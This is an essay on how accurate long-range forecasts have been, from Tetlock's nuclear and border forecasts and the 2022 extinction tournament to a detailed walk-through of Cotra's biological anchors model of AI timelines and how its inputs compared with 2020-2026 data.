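Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the lead time had a statistically significant influence. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology again did better than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so the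 study found no general bias in timing that a reader could correct for.

Muehlhauser was not convinced by Fye and colleagues' baseline model of random guessing, but their methodology was unusually transparent, so he commissioned a follow-up from the same group. That study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), aimed to check at least 400 forecasts and find out which methods, subjects and lead times gave better results. Muehlhauser chose source documents that were prepared with some care, looked at least ten years ahead and were written for a serious audience. The team registered its plan in advance.

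The result was still hard to use, because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study recorded an error of 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. The study also gave many forecasts a timing error of zero even though they did not predict when something would happen, such as the statement that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

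Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, so its overall success rate is weak evidence. He found many of the same weaknesses in every retrospective study he identified, including one by Kott and Perconti (2018).

### Political forecasts after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in the research behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked specialists about countries both inside and outside their field, and had them give probabilities for precisely worded outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The options covered every possibility, so he knew how well random guessing would do.

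Tetlock later wrote that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out", but the decline in the book is smaller than that suggests. Open Philanthropy's notes compare forecasts one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. The average gap between the specialists' stated probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16, and the share of the variation in outcomes that their forecasts captured fell from about 16% to 13%. People forecasting outside their field did almost as well, and their calibration was slightly better on the longer forecasts. The book included only a few ten-year forecasts, because hardly any had resolved by then.

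Some of the remaining questions resolved in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, with lead times of five, ten and 25 years. They all judged whether each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power, and the 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible changes of national borders. People counted as specialists if the subject was central to their careers, which made 15 of them specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

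The table gives the Brier scores. One baseline puts the probability of any change at zero. The other gives every country the observed frequency of changes, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Questions | Lead time | Changes that happened | "No change" baseline | Frequency baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
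| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists clearly beat both baselines on nuclear weapons at ten and 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists, so their advantage did not come simply from raising the alarm more often.

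Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the baselines, but their error was about a third lower than the frequency baseline's at five and ten years and only about an eighth lower at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the results for the two subjects differ because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the political causes of a secession are much less clear.

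These results are the best evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only three countries in the study became nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The comparison of specialists with non-specialists uses 126 combinations of country and lead time, but many involve the same countries, so there are far fewer than 126 independent tests. Forecasters had to choose probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they acknowledge that this made success more likely.

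A companion text, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, uses a measure that can be read as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and perfect sorting scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and non-specialists 0.89. The text attributes such high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

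The baselines were also fairly weak. One that gives Sweden and Pakistan the same chance of building a bomb is easy to beat. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence, but they did not score a rule based on such questions. If that rule had done as well as the specialists, the specialists' skill would have been knowing which facts to look at, which is still useful and much easier to copy.

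The study includes one check that needs no waiting, which is whether a person's probabilities fit together. If the chance of an event in each period is $f$, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T.$$

If the risk of an event is constant, someone who gives it a 20% chance in the next five years should give it 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. People who started at 10% or more usually raised their later figures too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula and were also the more accurate group. Constant risk is a poor assumption for an AI milestone, because in most timeline models the yearly chance rises as computing grows and then perhaps falls. For AI forecasts, the check can therefore catch only outright contradictions, such as a higher probability by 2035 than by 2045.

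### Near-term accuracy as a guide to distant forecasts

If people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over fifty, we could use their near-term scores to decide whose distant forecasts to trust. Tetlock could look into this because the 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the non-specialists at 13% and 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave nearly the same figures for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so the specialists' better record gives no reason to change the distant estimate.

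A nuclear war could also have erased the specialists' lead. Tetlock and colleagues calculated the scores as if one had occurred between 1997 and 2007, and the specialists' Brier score would have been worse than the non-specialists', at 0.85 against 0.73. A good record on rare disasters is little evidence of skill until a disaster happens, because until then whoever gave the lowest probability has the best score.

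The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested the link on a larger scale. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months with 169 people. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 89 experts in relevant fields and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. The participants forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had to explain their reasons to each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups did not come to agree, though the organisers had hoped that discussion and prizes would lead them to.

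By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change", and it did not beat the trend.

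The institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones.

Near-term skill may still be useful for distant questions despite this result. Thirty-eight questions over three years give only an imprecise measure of a person's skill, which weakens its correlation with anything else. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, so they had little to do with the reasons people disagree about extinction. For now, comparing the two sides' tournament scores cannot settle a dispute about 2100.

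### The direction of the errors on AI

The tournament's forecasters consistently underestimated AI progress. The institute looked at language models' scores on three tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

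| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. In 2022 the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a much lower chance than either Christiano or Yudkowsky had in 2021. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, so the real figure is much lower and may be not much above the 3.7 to 1 from the Olympiad alone.

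Forecasters underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

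The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on how AI would develop during 2025. They were very different from the tournament's participants. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as a fairly junior group that expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the outcomes as follows.

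| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
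| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group forecast the benchmarks well, with two forecasts close to exact, one too high and two too low. It underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two, partly because the survey's starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue rate was already about \$6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only \$19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The group also underestimated how soon OpenAI would rate its models as a high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median probability was 30%, and it happened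 within the year.

A group that was probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other still underestimated AI's commercial growth, and it overestimated public worry about AI by a factor of about three. Forecasters seem to do better on benchmarks, where they can extrapolate from past scores, than on AI's effects on society, where there is less data.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. The share that contained the true value ranged from 87% for SWE-Bench Verified to 58% for revenue. These percentages are a weak test of calibration because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The revenue question drew more than a hundred intervals, but they were all tested against one result, which many of them missed.

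Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance, so the scores don't favor either timeline. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising and points out that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree less about the next benchmark scores than about what those scores mean for when human-level AI will arrive.

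One of the Forecasting Research Institute's next projects was a longitudinal panel, which repeatedly asks the same experts about AI progress. This would allow another kind of check, because a panel that revised its forecasts towards faster progress year after year would fail the martingale test.

### Two substitutes for waiting

Some questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, will not resolve while the forecasters can still collect a reward. Reciprocal scoring offers them a reward anyway. Two groups work on the same question separately, and each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of the other group. If forecaster $i$ in the first group gives a probability $f_i$ and the second group's median is $m$, the penalty is

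$$(f_i - m)^2.$$

The organisers can work this out on the day the forecasts close. The idea is that the two groups can't coordinate, so a forecaster's best guess at what careful strangers will conclude is whatever the evidence supports. Forecasters therefore have a reason to study the evidence and not to exaggerate.

Reciprocal scoring can show that forecasters made an effort and that one group understands another's reasoning, but it can't detect an error that both groups share. On AI, both groups were wrong in the same direction. Suppose the organisers had scored superforecasters on the Olympiad question against the experts' 8.6%. A superforecaster who said 8.6% would have had no penalty, and one who said 60% would have had a penalty of 0.26. Against the actual result in July 2025, their Brier scores would have been 0.84 and 0.16 (lower is better), so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded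 the worse forecast.

Researchers can test the incentive on questions that resolve soon. They can pay some forecasters for predicting the other group's forecasts and others for predicting the outcome, then compare their accuracy. A good result would show that the method gets people to make an honest effort, but not that an honest effort is enough to answer a question about 2100 accurately.

Forecasters can also use conditional questions to split a distant question into parts, some of which resolve early. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other reverses these two numbers. Their overall forecasts are identical, so the outcome alone could not show which of them understood the situation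 better. But as it became clear that the regime would last, the first person's forecast should have risen towards 90%, while the second's stayed near 20%.

North Korea did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The second person's forecast of the regime's survival was better by a factor of 4.5, and the first person's forecast of its weapons programme was better by the same factor. A scorer who had only the 18% could not have seen either difference.

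Disagreements about AI are harder to resolve in this way because they are so large. For "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 208.

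Suppose both groups agree on an early sign to watch for by 2030, with an 80% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise. This is a strong sign, with a Bayes factor of 4. If it appears, the concerned group should move from 20% to 50%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The gap in percentage points grows, although both have updated correctly. An outsider undecided between the groups also learns little about which is right. The concerned group gave the sign a 32% chance of appearing and the sceptics gave it 20%, so its appearance favours the concerned group by only 1.6 to 1.

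An early sign distinguishes two camps better when they disagree about how likely it is, but such a sign is hard to find when both camps expect a similar near future. Even if they find one, only their forecasts of the sign itself can be scored early. The probability of catastrophe given the sign is a forecast about 2100, and nobody can score it before then.

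## How the biological anchors model turns computing trends into a date

Ajeya Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* also splits a distant question into parts, dividing when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive into four inputs, three of which are trends that people can follow from year to year. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra wrote the report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy and posted it as a draft in September 2020, with a spreadsheet in which readers could replace her numbers with their own. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she explained that she had worked mostly on the structure and that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

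She asked in which year a developer could afford the compute to train a single transformative model, whose copies would raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. This is a narrower question than the title suggests. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the year is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive by any route, because training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build it. The limit is only rough because a developer who can pay for the compute may still lack the right training data.

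The first input is the compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. The other three (algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending) determine how fast developers approach that amount.

### Estimating the compute requirement from the brain

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra started from the human brain. Her central estimate was that the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She assumed that a model designed with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or $10^{16}$ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or three or four words for a language model. From the usual ratio of computation to size in neural networks, she inferred that the model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

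Training costs far more than running the model, because it takes an enormous number of examples. Cotra estimated the training compute $C$ as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the compute per subjective second, $H$ is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples. She took $K \approx 1700$ and $\alpha \approx 0.8$ from how data requirements had grown with size in existing models. An exponent of 0.8 means a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

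She tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed an hour of play per example, $3 \times 10^9$ parameters and $10^{11}$ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. The formula gives about $6.5 \times 10^{10}$ examples and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. (Her printed calculation uses $10^{11}$ as the parameter count, but her answer matches $3 \times 10^9$.) At $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, the training run would have cost \$200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

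### Task length in training

Cotra called $H$ the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. "Task length" is a simpler name, and it avoids confusion with the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later defined. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its task length may be a second or less. If people judge a novel-writing model only on finished books, its task length could be years.

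With Cotra's central values for $F$ and $P$, the formula gives $6.5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP per second of task length, so one-second tasks would require about $10^{31}$ FLOP and one-year tasks about $2 \times 10^{38}$. She thought every value from one second to several years plausible, and called task length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra's argument for long tasks starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players need a few years. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that engineers could write such a learning method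 by hand, so training would have to produce it, a process called meta-learning. Natural selection produced the human ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need tasks just as long.

She also saw several ways around this. Human raters can reward actions that usually lead to good results later, as parents do when they praise a child for finishing homework. A model might learn a skill on short tasks and then apply it to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat strong players after training with a task length of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

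Real training would mix tasks of many lengths, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one simple model Cotra tried, a fraction $q$ of the examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. If $q$ is 0.8, the average task length is 15 minutes, and if it is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years. The required compute differs by a factor of about 150,000. Cotra said she was very uncertain how the lengths would average out.

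### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra set up six hypotheses, the biological anchors, each with its own probability distribution, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. She gave a seventh weight to the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

| Anchor | Basis | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
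| Short tasks | Brain-sized network, tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter for each byte of the human genome, tasks of 1 to 32 years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium tasks | Brain-sized network, tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long tasks | Brain-sized network, tasks of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
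| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied $10^{15}$ FLOP per second by the billion seconds in 32 years to get $10^{24}$ FLOP. She then multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models already needed far more experience than a child gets. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the $10^{16}$ seconds since the first neurons by $10^{21}$ creatures alive at a time and by the $10^4$ FLOP per second of a tiny worm's nervous system. She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others.

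She tested the genome anchor against what researchers had already achieved. A human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a mouse's is about the same size. If one parameter per byte were enough, a model that learns new video games would have cost under \$3 million to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build one, so she counted this against the anchor.

Cotra also lowered the probability of the smallest estimates, based on what had already been trained. AlphaStar's training run used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, the most of any in 2019. She reasoned that if that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore removed all the probability below $10^{23}$ FLOP and a shrinking share of it between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. This cut about 10% of the short-task anchor's probability and about 30% of the lifetime anchor's, which raised the lifetime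 anchor's median from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She was fairly confident about the top of the range, giving a probability of about 90% that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough. She described the division among the lower anchors as more debatable and dependent on intuition. The weights put 35% on anchors that need less compute than medium tasks and 35% on anything that needs more, so the middle of the combined distribution lies near the medium-task anchor. Critics have questioned whether biology is any guide to how much compute AI needs, but the rest of the calculation works the same way for any compute target.

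### The three trends

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed the compute requirement would fall more slowly, halving every two years for the medium-task, long-task and evolution anchors and about every three years for the others. Many research groups compete directly on image classification, but nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative model, so improvements would have to come indirectly. She also limited the total gain, from a factor of about 100 for the two anchors that need the least compute to 100,000 for evolution, because a method that already needs little compute leaves less room for improvement.

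Cotra spent less time on this input than on any other. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, who compared three of her inputs with forecasts from the 2022 tournament, quote her as saying there is "massive room for judgment" in how much to slow the measured rate.

Cotra assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years until it had grown a millionfold. This was a compromise between the recent trend, with a doubling time of about 3.5 years, and an older, faster trend that had lasted much longer. An adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was more consistent with a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. She also expected one-time gains of sixfold from chips specialised for deep learning, threefold from more efficient communication and twofold from less precise arithmetic.

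Cotra thought her hardware price forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers. She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts, and she trusted the trend only until about 2040. At the rate she assumed, a millionfold gain in computation per dollar takes 50 years, while Farmer and Lafond tested their extrapolations of technology costs only up to 20 years ahead.

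The third trend was spending. AlphaStar's training cost about \$1 million, and Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run in 2020 had cost \$2 million to \$8 million, so her starting point was uncertain by a factor of four. She expected spending on the largest run to grow rapidly until 2025 and then more slowly, doubling every two years. She capped it at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, using past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide. The slowdown is largely a judgement about what developers would be willing to pay, and it has a large effect on the date.

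### A formula for the date

A simplified version of the model fits in one line. Let $A$ be the effective compute that developers can afford today, $R$ the compute a transformative model needs with today's algorithms, and $g$ the factor by which affordable effective compute grows each year. After $t$ years developers can afford $A g^t$. Setting this equal to $R$ and taking logarithms gives the number of years to wait:

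$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(R/A)}{\log_{10} g}.$$

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Cotra counted algorithmic progress as a fall in the requirement, while the formula counts it as growth in what developers can afford, but both give the same date. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of the same type, counts it the same way as the formula.

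Suppose developers could afford a training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, about the size of AlphaStar's, and transformative AI requires $10^{35}$, a round number near the medium-task anchor. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains $\log_{10} 3.6 \approx 0.556$ orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in $12/0.556 \approx 21.6$ years, so transformative AI becomes affordable in about 2042.

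Because the date depends on the logarithm of the target $R$, a tenfold error in $R$ moves it by only 1.8 years at this growth rate. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but the formula puts them only 23 years apart, in 2029 and 2052. The gap of five orders of magnitude between Cotra's two mixes of task lengths moves the date by about nine years.

Constant growth is the least realistic part of the example, and an error in the growth rate affects every year of the wait. After 2025, Cotra's rates are 1.32-fold a year for price-performance, 1.41-fold for spending and 1.41-fold for algorithms (at the medium-task rate), or about 2.6-fold combined. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would require spending to nearly double every year. That is plausible for her scale-up before 2025, but she expected spending to double only every two years afterwards.

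The model also caps the total gain from better algorithms. For the medium-task anchor, Cotra set the cap at a factor of about 1,000, which ten halvings would reach by 2040. The table adds the two complications to the example one at a time.

| Assumption about growth | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year throughout | 22 years | 2042 |
| 3.6-fold until 2025, then 2.6-fold | 27 years | 2047 |
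| The same, with no algorithmic progress after 2040 | 31 years | 2051 |

Together they delay the date by nine years with the target unchanged. Her ceiling on spending would barely matter in this example, since the largest run would cost nearly \$200 billion by 2051, just under 1% of the US economy in 2020. But if spending had grown faster before 2025, it would have reached the ceiling sooner, and after that it could have grown only as fast as the economy.

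### The output

The full model replaces the single target with the whole weighted distribution. For each year $t$, it works out what share $S_i(t)$ of each anchor's distribution developers can afford by then, and adds up the shares using the weights $w_i$:

$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i\,S_i(t).$$

Suppose that by some year developers could afford enough compute to cover 90% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, half of the short-task anchor's, 20% of the genome anchor's, 10% of the medium-task anchor's and none of the others'. The weighted probability would be $0.045 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03$, or about 20%. It can never exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that if the evolution anchor falls short, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

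Her best-guess inputs gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of a forecast that drew on her report, gives the probability by 2036 as 18% with those inputs, 2% with her conservative set and 45% with her aggressive set. A reader who found both alternative sets reasonable would have learned little about 2036 from the model.

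Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because it leaves out obstacles, such as regulation, that could cause delays. She thought it underestimated the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably find routes that don't depend on scaling up 2020 algorithms. Both corrections narrow the distribution, but she did not quantify either.

### The inputs that could be checked by 2025

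Cotra's forecasts of the three trends start from specific values for 2025, so five years were enough to test some of the model. The table separates what measurements could show in that time from what they could not.

| Input | Observable within five years | Not observable within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price | FLOP per dollar in 2025 | The doubling time up to 2100, and whether gains stop at a millionfold |
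| Spending | The cost of the largest training run by 2025, and whether growth then slows | Whether spending stops at 1% of GDP |
| Algorithmic progress | The rate on existing benchmarks | The rate for a transformative model, and the total gain possible |
| Compute needed | How the number of examples grows with model size | The task length required, and which anchor is right |

Even the observable entries are hard to check. Companies don't publish every training run, and Cotra warned that a run of a given size might finish well before anyone reported it. Benchmark progress is measurable, but she deliberately assumed a slower rate than the benchmarks showed, so fast progress on image classification would not by itself prove her wrong.

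The compute requirement is the hardest input to check, but developers could have tested part of it early. Cotra's formula implies that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could produce a model that learns new video games as fast as a person, and a developer with \$200 million could have tried this in 2020. A clear failure would have suggested that the formula was too optimistic, although the developer might also have chosen the wrong training method.

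The other test, which she had already applied to AlphaStar, is whether a training run transforms the economy. Each larger run that doesn't removes some probability from the anchors with the lowest compute estimates. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP that didn't transform the economy would count against part of the lifetime anchor's range, but would hardly affect the medium-task anchor, whose median is more than eight orders of magnitude higher. Larger runs can therefore show within a few years that the lowest estimates were too low, but only a run that produces transformative AI could show that the highest were too high.

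## The biological anchors model against the data of 2020 to 2026

Three of the four inputs to Cotra's 2020 model are trends, which by 2026 could be checked against six years of data. She came fairly close on hardware prices and spending, but algorithmic progress ran more than twice as fast as she had assumed. That error explains much of the gap between her median of about 2050 and the dates near 2030 that the same kind of model gives with newer figures. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using numbers that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch AI.

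The table compares Cotra's forecasts with what happened and with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants forecast some of the same inputs two years later.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Tournament (2022) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | About $4 \times 10^{17}$ in 2025, growing 1.32-fold a year | Lower than Cotra's | About $6 \times 10^{17}$ for GPT-4 in 2022, $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ for the best chip on paper; growth of 1.26- to 1.6-fold a year |
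| Cost of the largest training run | \$1 billion by 2025 | Under \$50 million in 2024; high-end estimate for 2025 of \$70 million | About \$400 million for GPT-4.5; growth of about 2.6-fold a year |
| Length of training runs | Not a separate input | No comparable forecast | Probably up to 1.3-fold growth a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.26- to 1.41-fold a year | Image classifiers only | About 3-fold a year, with estimates from 2-fold to 60-fold |

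### Hardware prices, spending and the length of runs

Cotra's growth rate for FLOP per dollar was about right. Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar on leading chips grew about 1.26-fold a year (0.1 orders of magnitude). Other choices of start and end year give 1.35-fold to 1.6-fold. But her 2020 starting value of $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar was too low, and in 2022 she raised it by a factor of $2.5 \times 2.5 \times 1.5$, or nearly ten.

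The size of this error depends on the measure. At full speed, the best chip of about 2023 offered $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar, ten times what Cotra's trend implied for 2025. Developers never get a chip's full speed in training, so a finished run is a fairer test. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took roughly $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and cost about \$50 million by Epoch AI's estimate. This works out to $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, 3.4 times what her trend implied for that year. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, an error of 3.4-fold to tenfold in the starting level moves the date by one to two years.

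Cotra's spending forecast was too high. She expected the largest run to cost \$80 million by the end of 2021 and \$1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 had cost about \$4.6 million in 2020, and Epoch AI put GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about \$400 million. Developers may have finished larger undisclosed runs, which Cotra thought likely in 2020, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Her budget for 2025 was 2.5 times too high, but this was partly offset by her estimate of FLOP per dollar, which was between 3.4 and ten times too low. Her forecast of physical compute in 2025 was therefore between 1.4 and four times too low, which is good for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grew several hundredfold.

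Alexander lists the length of training runs as a factor that Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson both ignored. His table defines spending as money for chips and data centres. Length matters on that definition, because a developer who uses the same chips for three months instead of one gets three times the compute. Cotra, however, forecast the cost of the run itself, which triples when the run is three times as long, so her spending forecast already accounts for the extra compute. The omission does matter for a model like Davidson's, which starts from purchases of chips.

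Epoch AI estimated that spending grew about 2.6-fold a year and physical compute about 4.6-fold. If chips improved 1.35-fold a year, spending and hardware together account for 3.5-fold growth, leaving a factor of 1.3. If chips improved 1.6-fold, the remaining factor is only 1.1. This remainder gives a rough idea of what longer training runs could have added, though some of it may arise only because the estimates cover different years.

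### The tournament's forecasts of the same inputs

The tournament's participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, with two more years of data than Cotra had, but did worse than she did on the two inputs that depend on spending. They forecast that the most expensive run of 2024 would cost less than OpenAI was already spending on GPT-4 in 2022. Even their high-end estimate put the largest run of 2025 at about \$70 million and had spending take more than six years to double, reaching \$140 million around 2032. Microsoft had invested \$1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, so the high-end figure for a single run in 2032 was less than a third of the value of the computing Microsoft had already supplied.

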